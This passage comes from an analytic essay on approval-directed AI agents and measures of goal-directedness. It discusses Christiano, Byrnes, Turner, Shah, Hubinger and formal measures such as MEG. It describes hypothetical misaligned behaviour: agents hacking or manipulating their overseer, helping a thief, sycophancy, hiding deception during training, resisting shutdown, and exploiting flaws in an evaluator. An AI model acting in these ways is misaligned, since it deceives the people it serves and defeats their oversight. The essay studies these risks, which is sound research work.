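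Christiano's argument requires Hugh to also rate actions Arthur didn't take. If he rates only what Arthur does, Arthur's examples will consist of notes rated 0.7 and plain bookings rated 0.6, and an agent that learns the average rating of each action will conclude that Hugh prefers the notes. It will behave exactly like the approval-seeking agent, although nothing in its code refers to winning approval. Ratings of the alternatives would show that Hugh preferred the plain booking on every occasion.

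### Could a takeover justify itself?

In Christiano's example, Hugh prefers Y to X whatever mood he is in. An action could instead reverse Hugh's preferences. A commenter worried that Arthur might predict that it would escape and afterwards enter high ratings for whatever had helped it escape. If Arthur acted on those ratings now, it would cause the escape it had predicted.

Christiano worked through a similar case with two actions, doing nothing and hacking Hugh. We can add some numbers. Suppose that Hugh as he is now would give 0.8 to doing nothing and 0 to hacking, while a hacked Hugh would give 0 to doing nothing and 1 to hacking. One-step AIXI compares the 0.8 it would get for doing nothing with the 1 it would get for hacking, so it hacks. Arthur first estimates the probability *p* that it will hack, and then calculates:

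- **Expected rating of doing nothing:** 0.8(1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*
- **Expected rating of hacking:** 0 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*

(Christiano's comment swaps the two probabilities, but his conclusion fits this version.) If *p* is 0.1, doing nothing scores 0.72 and hacking scores 0.1. If *p* is 0.6, hacking scores 0.6 and doing nothing scores 0.32. The two are equal when *p* is 4/9. So Arthur does nothing if it expects not to hack Hugh, but has a reason to hack him if it expects to.

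Christiano conceded it was hard to know what would happen, because lower-level parts of the agent would have to break the tie between the two consistent predictions. But he thought this was a different problem from AIXI's pursuit of reward, since Arthur has no intrinsic incentive to take over and would have one only if it introduced one itself. He thought the main vulnerability was to outsiders. Suppose a thief plans to steal Hugh's account tomorrow and give the highest ratings to any action that helped him do it. If Arthur confidently predicts that the thief will succeed, it may start helping him today.

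Christiano proposed keeping Arthur's actions small. He also proposed defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. With that definition, *p* drops out of the calculation, and hacking gets 0 because the Hugh who rates it hasn't been hacked. Without it, Arthur would still pass the test with X and Y, but it would be predicting a future event that its own behaviour can affect. So a version of Arthur that learns from examples uses approval purely as a standard only if its designers define approval this way. In Christiano's main version, the ratings are hypothetical, so an attack on the real Hugh needn't affect them.

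### Pride and the imagined admirer

Byrnes thinks people already do something like this. He is sceptical of Christiano's amplification scheme but wanted to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without it. He is interested in "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn and choose roughly as the human brain does.

Byrnes's March 2026 post describes a man called Alex who takes pride in being honest. Byrnes claims that behind this pride is at least one person whom Alex greatly admires and who thinks honesty is important. Byrnes calls this person Hugh as well. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. If the trick worked, it would impress Hugh later. But as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad to him and he drops it.

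On this account, the imagined Hugh plays the role that the current human plays in Demski's parallel. Byrnes had argued earlier that human desires resemble those of observation-utility agents, since many people would refuse to wirehead if offered the chance. Pride would be the human version of the second trick.

Byrnes proposes that the mechanism is Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's innate reward system. When Alex believes that someone he likes or admires thinks well of him, his brain produces a small burst of pleasure. Through generalisation, he comes to feel the same pleasure when he only imagines that person's reaction. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, uses this to explain why humans don't always seek power ruthlessly. He is still working out the theory, and the example would show less if pride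 turned out to work differently.

Byrnes qualifies the story in two footnotes. The story depends on what Alex believes about Hugh, who may not actually care about honesty at all. Alex may still trick Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride.

Some commenters doubted that the human case helps much. One argued that if a judge's limited knowledge holds people back too, then humans don't show that the problem can be solved. The commenter wondered whether this was why people as able as John von Neumann went into mathematics, where others can check the results, rather than philosophy or long-range strategy. Byrnes answered that he was making a narrower and weirder point. A string theorist might take pride in behaving as Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, although neither could evaluate string theory. The imagined approval guides how the theorist behaves, but not how they do the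 physics. This partly avoids the problem of the judge's limited knowledge, but only where the judge could recognise good conduct without understanding the work.

The commenter replied that people in philosophy and strategy seem mostly to want the approval of real people, and asked what would correct an imagined admirer whose approval diverged from what is good. Byrnes said that he wasn't interested in what people mainly do. He argued that if a few people sometimes act from a self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it, then brains can do this and he can try to work out how. He said that this motive grows out of a lifetime of real approval but is not the same as planning to get more of it. The people he describes in effect face a harsher version of the test with X and Y, in which the action they think right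 also loses them the approval of everyone around them.

Byrnes said he had no plan for correcting the imagined admirer. In July, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he described a dilemma that makes the question harder, about a system that learns what is good from labels supplied by somebody or something else. If the system keeps learning from new labels, inventions will eventually take it into situations where the labels no longer match what anyone intended. If it stops, its own growing understanding will gradually change the meaning of what it learned earlier.

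Another commenter suspected that Approval Reward is a substitute for long-term cooperation, because Hugh would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick. The commenter also thought people seek approval from groups they identify with, so copies of an AI system might come to seek one another's approval instead of ours. A reader of the 2025 post suggested that Approval Reward is hard to cheat in humans because we can't edit our own minds and other people are hard to fool. A capable AI system might be able to edit its own mind and fool people. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work on such a system, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

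In the July notes, Byrnes addresses this worry through a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The pessimist observes that Approval Reward also gives people a desire for prestige. A superintelligence with that desire might brainwash humanity into adoring it and then alter our brains so that we could adore it more. The pessimist adds that Byrnes pictures getting caught when he feels tempted to lie, and that a sufficiently capable system would not. The optimist answers that Byrnes dreads getting caught even by people who wouldn't mind the lie, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. Pride in being honest and correct, rather than fear of disapproval, explains this pattern. Byrnes concludes that some such motives can survive a great imbalance of power but arise only in certain setups.

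Byrnes doubts that winning Hugh's approval is the right setup. Hugh expresses approval every time he approves of the system, but the system is being honest on only some of those occasions. Coming across as honest is also easier to learn, because it helps the system predict how people will react. He therefore expects this sort of training to make the system want to come across in a way Hugh approves of, rather than want to be what Hugh would approve of. The honest report in the table has the same problem, since it scores equally well whichever of these desires produced it. Byrnes prefers to start with a system that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things, and hopes it will come to take pride in telling people the truth.

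His pessimist argues that a system motivated by immediate human approval will be sycophantic, and one motivated by eventual approval will brainwash people. These objections apply to approval as an outcome, but the pessimist has another that also applies to approval as a standard. A system that models itself on what most people consider helpful will still be sycophantic, because people don't usually find it helpful when somebody keeps arguing with them after they have asked to drop the subject. Hugh might be more tolerant after a few hours' thought. If not, an Arthur that applies Hugh's judgement perfectly will tell him what he wants to hear.

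### What would Arthur's goal be?

A carpenter who wants a shelf 90 centimetres long uses her tape measure as a standard. Repainting the tape to get a reading of 90 wouldn't help her, because her goal is the shelf. So we can't conclude that Arthur has no goal merely because it uses approval as a standard. We need to ask what corresponds to the shelf in Arthur's case.

The obvious candidate for Arthur's goal is whatever Hugh's judgement favours, which may include changes to Hugh's own mind. Using Hugh's approval as a standard removes Arthur's motive to tamper with Hugh's judgement to get a better rating, but Arthur will still do what Hugh would approve of. If Hugh wants to give up smoking and would approve of Arthur talking him out of each cigarette by any means available, Arthur will manipulate him. It will also mislead Hugh's customers if Hugh would approve of that.

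We could instead try to make approval itself the goal by adding up Arthur's ratings over a year, but this gives the wrong predictions whichever day's Hugh does the rating. Suppose Hugh rates each day's action on that day. Arthur could then spend Monday making Hugh easier to please. If this lowered Monday's rating by 0.7 and raised every other day's by 0.2, the total would rise by 72.1. Arthur doesn't actually do this, because Monday's Hugh disapproves of the scheme. Suppose instead that Monday's Hugh rates the whole year. If Hugh changed his mind on Tuesday about how to run his affairs, Arthur would get a higher total by ignoring the change. He doesn't actually ignore it, because on Tuesday he consults Tuesday's Hugh.

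The only aim that fits is to take the action Hugh would rate highest right now, an aim that Arthur has anew at each moment. It resembles the utility function Carlsmith suggested for an agent that won't lie at time *t*, which also has to be replaced a moment later. We can call Arthur's aim a goal in the everyday sense, as the critic of Shah's definition did. But IssaRice's worry that an agent might trick its overseer into approving applies when approval is an outcome the agent tries to bring about, not when it is a standard for choosing actions.

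The two also differ when Hugh reaches for the off switch. An agent that adds up the ratings it receives would lose all its future ratings if he switched it off, so it has a reason to stop him whatever he thinks about off switches. Arthur doesn't count future ratings, so losing them gives it no reason to resist.

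## Can a goal reappear inside an approval-directed agent?

Before Arthur can choose an action, it has to work out what Hugh would say, and it may pursue a goal while doing that. Christiano thought this was probably the most important of his three concerns.

Say Arthur needs to predict how Hugh would rate a plan for reorganising his company. It could read last year's accounts, simulate the reorganisation or go through Hugh's old emails. If it picks whichever would make its prediction most accurate, it is pursuing accuracy as a goal. An agent that cared enough about accuracy would also have a use for more computers and more information about Hugh's private life.

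### Approving of the thinking as well

Christiano's answer was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then read the accounts because Hugh would rate that step highly, not because it improves the prediction. Christiano argued that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly will together produce behaviour he approves of, just as steps that maximise X together produce behaviour that maximises X.

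For example, he had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule worked rather badly. He could instead have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B" and trained a model to predict his answer. The same model could have decided when to ask him. He admitted that such parts might be harder to build in general, because there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of.

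Christiano thought that an agent whose search steps also need Hugh's approval could be better for Hugh than one that maximises his approval. Suppose Hugh would rate the best honest plan for the company 0.8, but would rate a disastrous plan 0.95 because he doesn't understand it. An agent that uses whatever search method finds the highest rating will choose the disastrous plan. If each step of the search also needs Hugh's approval, the agent won't look for plans that he misjudges, because he wouldn't approve of looking for them. So the two designs can behave differently, and "get the highest rating from Hugh" is a poor description of the second.

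However, deciding whether Hugh would approve of a step takes further steps. A computer has to move data between registers to estimate his approval of anything, including of moving data between registers. Christiano accepted that approval stops making sense at this level, but replied that goals do too. The cost-minimising agent moves data between registers because that is the next instruction in the program, not because it believes this will get Hugh a cheaper ticket. Similarly, an agent can follow a rule of thumb without thinking about the goal the rule was chosen to serve.

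This reply ends the regress, and it also affects the definition of goal-directedness. If an agent can be goal-directed even though most of its parts have no goal, it can presumably also lack a goal even though one of its parts has one. For example, a thermostat in Arthur's cooling system doesn't make Arthur goal-directed. But moving data between registers is harmless because so little can go wrong in a single move. A component that makes long plans might also be "just the next instruction", and that description wouldn't make it safe.

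There is also some doubt about what an internally approval-directed agent would do instead of searching for the highest score. IssaRice quotes a sceptic who took the proposal to mean that the agent won't search exhaustively because its overseer disapproves of doing so. The sceptic complained that nobody had written down the mathematics of the alternative, which might be much the same search with the same problems. This seems a fair complaint about the 2014 essay, which describes the alternative only informally.

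### Predicting a person who has goals

Hugh makes plans, so a system that predicts Hugh has to predict planning. IssaRice's collection of objections includes the claim that any system able to predict a human in a room must use some goal-seeking machinery. If the system simulates the human in enough detail, the simulated human might try to break out.

In an online discussion with Christiano, one participant described a version of this argument from Nate Soares. Simulating Hugh's brain atom by atom would take too much computation. The predictor is more likely to work out what Hugh is trying to achieve, plan how to achieve it, and use that plan as a guess at his. For a question that Hugh would answer in a minute, recognising familiar patterns may be enough. But if he would spend two weeks on a hard mathematical problem, the predictor has to decide which parts are worth working on, so it has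 to plan about as well as he does.

The participant worried that a predictor might be very good at planning but only mediocre at recognising what Hugh wants. It would predict well in training, then occasionally produce an excellent plan for the wrong purpose. In the extreme case, the predictor contains something with its own purpose, which predicts correctly except when an incorrect prediction would serve that purpose. The participant saw internal approval-direction as a remedy, since people would supervise the intermediate steps of planning, but wasn't completely convinced by Soares's argument in the first place.

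Others doubt that prediction requires any of this. Another participant pointed out that a system can learn to predict the weather without built-in knowledge of it, and that a rough model can predict much of what a person does. There is a similar disagreement about the post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, which argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objected that the post's examples begin with an advanced goal-seeking agent locked in a box and told to predict, whereas people actually make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

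Christiano thought the argument that hard prediction involves goal-seeking was mostly right. People constantly decide what to attend to and which line of thought to pursue, and he expected that a system able to predict them would need to do something similar. If designers don't build this in deliberately, it will probably appear somewhere in the model anyway, where nobody understands it. But while Soares and Yudkowsky thought researchers should settle the correct theory of decision-making in advance, Christiano thought an agent that defers to humans could start with a faulty theory and let them correct it later. That is a good reply if the fault is an ordinary mistake, but less reassuring if it is a process that benefits from staying uncorrected.

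But a system can plan on someone's behalf without wanting what they want. A chess commentator predicts the champion's next move by looking for the best one, perhaps many moves ahead, but she needn't care who wins. Suppose, though, that she has bet on the challenger and knows the champion can hear her. If she starts announcing bad moves, her forecasts depend on their effects as well as on what she expects to happen. We can test the component that predicts Hugh's ratings in the same way, by asking whether its answer would change if the answer had different consequences but Hugh's opinion stayed the same. If not, Arthur contains planning, but we have no reason yet to say that the predictor has a goal of its own.

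Christiano described another way a goal could get in, even if the predictor works perfectly. Hugh might accidentally specify the wrong overseer. If that overseer is intelligent and has its own purposes, it has a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise he would notice the error and fix it. Arthur would then deceive Hugh by following that overseer's judgement. Christiano didn't think this was a big deal, because a botched description of Hugh is unlikely to describe a different person of Hugh's intelligence and will probably just fail.

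### Goals that come from training

Designers now train most AI systems instead of writing their decision procedures by hand. In 2014 Christiano thought that one kind of training, black-box search, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent. In black-box search, designers test many candidate agents and keep those that behave intelligently, without looking at how they work. They might eventually find a very capable agent this way, but they would have only crude control over what it used its abilities for.

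He later changed his mind. In a note added to the essay, he said that powerful black-box search, or the gradual adjustment used to train neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents after all. He didn't offer a method, but said his priority had become either to make this work or to understand exactly what prevents it.

The main obstacle is that several different agents can do equally well in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether we would like a system that pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training will produce a system that pursues that objective. Even if Hugh's ratings are an excellent guide, training on them could produce an agent that wants something else and has learned that pleasing Hugh is useful for now.

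IssaRice summarises several of Christiano's replies. The overseer is supposed to be much smarter than the agent in training, which makes problems easier to spot, and obviously catastrophic actions will look bad to it. Designers can also use techniques that target an agent's worst behaviour, not its average. Hubinger is more doubtful about relying on the overseer's strength, because a trained system may find a more efficient way to do what it was trained to imitate and so become stronger than its overseer. Even a weaker system might manage to hide its deception.

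Hubinger suggests checking whether a model is myopic, a simpler property than deception. He calls a model myopic if it determines its output by some fixed standard, such as how close it comes to what a large hierarchy of people consulting one another would say, and non-myopic if it determines its output by the consequences. The two chess commentators differ in this way. In Hubinger's subtle example of non-myopia, a model trained to imitate a person who consults it might make its own answers simpler, and so less useful, because this makes the person easier to predict. The model is already choosing its outputs for their effects, though nothing it does looks like a bid for power.

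Even so, a successful Arthur can still be called "not goal-directed". If training on approval produces an agent that secretly wants money, that agent isn't approval-directed by Christiano's definition, even if its designers say it is. The risk is that nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour in training which kind it is.

### What a search does to a small error

The remaining objection applies even if every part of Arthur works as intended and has no hidden purpose. One commenter had expected an agent that follows a learned model of approval to get gradually worse as the model gets worse. Whether the decline is gradual depends on how many options the agent considers.

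Suppose Arthur chooses among 100,000 plans for the company, using a model of Hugh that is perfect except on one plan. That plan would ruin the company, and Hugh would score it 0, but the model scores it 0.99. The best of the other plans scores 0.95. The model's average error across all the plans is about 0.00001, so it would look excellent on almost any test. But if Arthur takes the highest-scoring plan, he will always choose the one that ruins the company.

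If Arthur instead picks at random from the top 0.1%, which researchers call quantilizing, it chooses among 100 plans and ruins the company 1 time in 100. The drawback is that it usually picks a plan slightly worse than the best. The table shows the results for different numbers of plans, assuming that each plan independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a trap like this one and that traps always get the top scores.

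| Plans considered | Chance of a trap, taking the top score | Chance of a trap, sampling from the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% | 1% |

Someone who chooses between three plans has a 1 in 33,000 chance of meeting a trap, so people can get by with quite unreliable judgement. Sampling isn't a complete solution, though. An agent with a 1% risk per decision has a 63% chance of falling into at least one trap over a hundred decisions. The designers also have to choose which plans to sample from, and if the model is wrong about 60 of its top 100 plans, sampling from those 100 will pick a misjudged plan 60% of the time.

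*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that when one AI system evaluates another, the system being evaluated is more likely to exploit its evaluator if designers train it directly on the evaluator's output. Exploitation is less likely if the system is pursuing something that has little to do with the evaluation, and the risk also depends on how much computing power the system has. At best, designers might be able to steer the system's search away from inputs that could fool the evaluator, as in Christiano's amplification scheme.

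In the example with 100,000 plans, Arthur reliably picks the one plan the model gets wrong, but it isn't aiming at a mistake. The predictor is the same whether Arthur takes the top score or samples, and only the search changes, so we can't locate a goal of exploiting Hugh in the predictor. The search doesn't have that goal either, because it would have taken the 0.95 plan if somebody had corrected the model.

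### Turner's charge

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks this is too favorable to approval-directed agents. In essays from 2022, he called an agent a "grader-optimizer" if its main or only aim is to get a high output from some procedure that evaluates plans. He included approval-directed agents, at least when they choose from a rich set of actions. He expected the problem to be fairly mild with a small set, but he thought three-paragraph descriptions in English would be rich enough for a clever agent to find seriously misleading ones.

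Turner's main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard. At first he would act the same either way. But her evaluations have flaws. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she overrates plans that involve spending time near him, and the son who cares about her evaluations starts hanging around the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds worse flaws, such as a string of scribbles on a blackboard that makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

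The other boy also uses judgement, but for a different purpose. In Turner's account, the boy walks away from friends who are discussing a video game because he predicts that they would distract him in maths. Someone suggested to Turner that the boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that the boy could make a mistake that foolish, but said he wouldn't be searching for ways to fool himself.

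This criticism still applies when approval is a standard rather than an outcome. Turner wasn't talking about tampering with a grader, and said the grader needn't exist. It could be what Albert Einstein would say about a plan. The boy at the gym applies his mother's present judgement to each plan, as Demski's remedy requires, and still ends up at the gym.

Shah's first objection was that Turner had compared a flawed grader with values that had been instilled correctly. The mother's attempt to instil a love of hard work might instead produce a boy who loves difficulty, and who takes ever harder courses while his grades fall. Similarly, an AI system trained to make diamonds may come to value pictures of diamonds if it is sometimes rewarded for them by mistake. Shah asked for a story in which a grader-optimizer fails and an agent with values of its own doesn't fail in a corresponding way. He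 also argued that the grader needn't be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an agent as intelligent as the grader.

Shah also argued that an agent with its own values can search for errors without meaning to. For example, an AI system that runs many diamond factories might find that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and it will keep finding energy-saving processes whose products are borderline cases of its concept of a diamond. A commenter replied that this system has a reason to protect the concept, since it wants real diamonds. Another pointed out that the system itself decides what counts as an error, and that something its programmers consider a trick may seem to it like a clever idea.

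Turner made the dispute more precise by sketching a program for a diamond-valuing agent. It starts with an empty plan, generates five modifications, accepts one if it should lead to more diamonds, and repeats. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary grader-optimizer, because the loop's only apparent purpose is to raise the output of the part that scores diamonds. The size of the search supports his view. Over 20,000 iterations the program examines 100,000 modifications, and if one of them is a trap with an unbeatable score, the program will accept it and never give it up.

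Turner answered that the two agents would think of different plans. An agent rewarded for high grades would learn to generate plans such as studying the grader's code, whereas one rewarded for diamonds would learn to think about diamonds. Shah agreed, but said the argument now depended on how each agent was trained, which Turner's comparison had left out.

Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about where the exact line was. Shah wanted a definition of "grader-optimizer" that included approval-directed agents, excluded Turner's program, and implied a high chance of disaster that didn't apply equally to agents with their own values. Neither found one. Without the last condition, the term would be as ad hoc as Shah's own note about goal-directedness.

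We can partly answer this by asking whose error it is. If Arthur has mispredicted Hugh, learning this lowers the plan's expected rating, and Arthur drops the plan. Arthur was trying to estimate Hugh's judgement, so it treats the error like any other false belief. But if Hugh would be fooled even after hours of thought, Arthur goes ahead despite learning this, because Hugh really would rate the plan highly. Arthur did the same on the bridge when it couldn't explain the vibration to Hugh.

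Turner's charge therefore applies to flaws in Hugh's judgement, but mostly not to flaws in Arthur's model of it. It also applies more to the simple version of Arthur than to the version whose thinking also needs approval. That version resembles the boy who walks away from his friends, since both avoid bad plans by controlling what they think about next. Unlike the boy, though, Arthur needs Hugh to recognise a dangerous line of thought before it has led anywhere.

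## What do formal measures of goal-directedness say about approval-directed agents?

Turner and Shah argued informally about which agents to group together. Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness with formulas or experiments. They didn't design these measures for approval-directed agents, so we have to work out most of the results for Arthur ourselves.

### What people expect a measure to capture

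Psychologists, philosophers and AI safety researchers write about goal-directedness for different purposes. Between them they have suggested five requirements for a good definition:

- Not every utility function can count as a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.
- Describing a system by its goal should help us explain and predict it, and should help more when the system is more goal-directed.
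- A goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change.
- A more goal-directed system takes account of consequences further into the future.
- A goal-directed system has at least a minimal ability to reach its goal, and a more goal-directed one gets there more efficiently.

We can also apply these requirements for definitions to Arthur. It adapts easily, as it did when the rules of noughts and crosses changed, and describing it by its goal helps us predict it if we know Hugh well. Its efficiency depends on which goal we have in mind, since Arthur is very good at finding actions that Hugh would rate highly but less good at producing results that Hugh doesn't understand. Whether approval is the right sort of goal depends on which restriction we choose, as we saw with snapshots and histories.

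Arthur does worst on far-sightedness, since any foresight has to come from Hugh. But far-sightedness matters mainly to AI safety researchers, because they worry about convergent instrumental subgoals. Psychologists will call behaviour goal-directed even when it aims at something a few seconds away. So a psychologist could call Arthur goal-directed where a safety researcher would hesitate, even if they agreed about everything Arthur does.

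### An agent or a device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about how the system is made. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, and the intentional stance usually works better for people. In his view, we can credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it.

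By that standard, Arthur has a goal. Without reading its code, we can correctly predict that it will buy the flexible ticket if we suppose that it wants to do whatever Hugh would rate highest and believes Hugh would rate that ticket highest.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's choice into a calculation. An observer watches a system and considers two kinds of description. A "device" description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" description gives a utility function and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability and then applies Bayes' rule:

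P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

Here *M*g is the average probability of the behaviour under the agent descriptions, and *M*d is its average probability under the device descriptions. In the idealised version, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ in the average, so shorter descriptions count for much more.

The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. In the device descriptions, it reacted to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which already allows about 10¹⁴ different devices. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a particular place as an agent.

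The utility functions in this scheme can depend on the whole history, including the system's own actions, so getting a high rating for its action is an allowed goal. But Arthur is still a borderline case, for much the same reason as a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as borderline, because the rule "start heating if it's too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the target".

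Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe Hugh's judgement. An observer can describe Arthur as an agent that wants a high rating or as a device that outputs the highest-rated action. Either description takes those 1,000 bits plus a few more, so the probability that Arthur is an agent stays somewhere near one half.

AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go without looking ahead, can be described as a device, by a huge list of numbers, or as an agent trying to win at Go. The agent description is shorter because it omits how to win, which the observer has to work out. By contrast, an observer who knows Arthur's goal has little left to work out, because Arthur only has to compare today's ratings.

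The result would change if every device had to be a crude table with one bit for each choice between two actions. The agent description would then become the shorter of the two after Arthur had faced a little over 1,000 different choices.

The scheme can also handle an agent that changes its goal. Orseau and colleagues allow a switch at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), or about four switches in the first hundred steps. Shah's assistant, which switched from X to Y when he did, could still count as an agent. If Shah changed his mind every few minutes, the assistant would look erratic to an observer who considered only X and Y as possible goals, but consistent to one who also considered "whatever Shah wants".

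### Arthur's score in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much we gain by predicting a system from a particular goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For behaviour π and utility function *U*, it is:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, *d* is the action it takes, *s* is what it knows at the time and *n* is the number of available actions. The comparison behaviours π′ represent agents that pursue *U* with varying degrees of success. Each is as random as it can be while achieving a given average utility, so it contains no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. We choose the π′ that best predicts what the system does, and subtract the score for guessing at random. For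 a single decision, π′ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and we choose π′ by adjusting β, which measures how reliably the agent picks the better action.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms they use). If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and if it moves at random, it scores 0.

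We can score Arthur in the same way. Suppose it books Hugh either a train or a flight, in four situations that are equally likely and equally important:

| Situation | Hugh would rate higher | Turns out better |
|---|---|---|
| A short journey | Train | Train |
| A journey across the sea | Flight | Flight |
| Snow at the airport | Train | Train |
| Signs of a rail failure that Arthur can't explain to Hugh | Train | Flight |

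Arthur always books the option Hugh would rate higher. If *U* is the rating of the chosen action, we can predict Arthur's choices perfectly, and Arthur scores the full 1 bit. If *U* is how well the journey turns out, our best prediction gives the better option a probability of 0.75. The average log probability of Arthur's choices is then 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = −0.81, compared with −1 for guessing, so Arthur scores 0.19 bits.

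An agent that always chose the better journey would score 1 bit for outcomes and 0.19 for ratings, the reverse of Arthur's scores. So Arthur is either maximally goal-directed or only slightly goal-directed, depending on whether we allow ratings as a target. People could agree on all these scores and still disagree about whether approval is a goal.

Arthur's score for outcomes also depends on how well Hugh judges. It would be 0.53 bits if Hugh's ratings picked the better option 90% of the time and 1 bit if they always did, though Arthur's program would be the same in each case. When Hugh judges well, his ratings track outcomes, so an agent that follows them also scores higher for outcomes.

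The score also depends on how much each situation matters. If the rail failure mattered three times as much as each of the other situations, Arthur's one bad choice would cancel its three good ones, and its score for outcomes would fall to 0. If it mattered ten times as much, the score would rise to about 0.09, because Arthur would look a little like an agent trying to make things go badly. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately give the worst possible performance the same score as the best, since neither is likely to be an accident. They mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

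Arthur's score for pursuing high ratings would be lower if Hugh were easier to please. If Hugh prefers one of four possible actions, Arthur scores 2 bits for taking it. If he likes two equally and dislikes the rest, Arthur scores 1 bit for taking either, and if he doesn't mind what Arthur does, it scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small simulated world with a cliff, where an agent had to reach a goal area. When they enlarged the area from one square to three, the best agent's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More kinds of behaviour would reach the larger area, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

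### Which variables should we allow?

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a utility function it can't affect. Arthur therefore scores 0 if the utility function depends only on Hugh's present opinions of trains and flights, because booking the train doesn't change them. But booking the train does determine which of Hugh's two ratings belongs to the chosen action, so Arthur can score 1 bit if the utility function is the rating of what Arthur does.

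They also warn against measuring a system's goal-directedness by its own actions. If we allow enough utility functions, one of them will be the trivial one that rewards whatever the system does, so any system that doesn't act randomly gets the maximum score. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as later states of the world.

The rating of a chosen action is an awkward case because it depends on both the action and Hugh's opinion. If we exclude it as too close to the action, we are left with Arthur's 0.19 bits. One good reason to keep it is that Arthur could fail to match Hugh's ratings, whereas no system can fail to match its own actions. Another is that, according to MacDermott and colleagues, we can fully appreciate the goal-directedness of a system that takes instructions only if we include the instruction among the variables. Shah's assistant is an example.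 If he wants X half the time and Y the other half, the assistant scores 0 for bringing about X and 1 bit for bringing about whichever he wants.

However, this argument for keeping the rating also implies that Shah's program, which plays noughts and crosses from a lookup table, is goal-directed towards following the table. The program could misread an entry and so fail to match its table. Shah didn't want to count this as goal-directedness. We could reply that the table is part of the program and Hugh isn't part of Arthur, but that reply depends on whose goal it is, which the formula doesn't take into account.

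A score also depends only on the situations the system encounters. If Arthur never encountered a rail failure, it would score 1 bit for ratings and 1 bit for outcomes, and so would an agent that cared only about outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate its true goals from those that happen to fit its behavior.

### Changing the consequences, then the ratings

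Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, had already proposed a test that does this. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They also use a mouse, this time on ice. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so it should go right. Then we make the ice worse, so that the mouse goes the way it intends with probability only 0.25, and we let it learn this. Trying to go right would now get the cheese with probability only 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese will try to go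 left.

A further step separates what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. We change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

To apply the test to Arthur, we can change how journeys turn out and tell Arthur that Hugh's ratings haven't changed. Then we can change the ratings and leave the journeys alone. For comparison, take an agent that wants the journey itself to go well:

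| What we change | Arthur | Agent that wants good journeys |
|---|---|---|
| How journeys turn out, with ratings fixed | Books as before | Adapts |
| Hugh's ratings, with journeys fixed | Adapts | Books as before |
| How journeys turn out, with Hugh free to revise his ratings | Adapts if the ratings change | Adapts |

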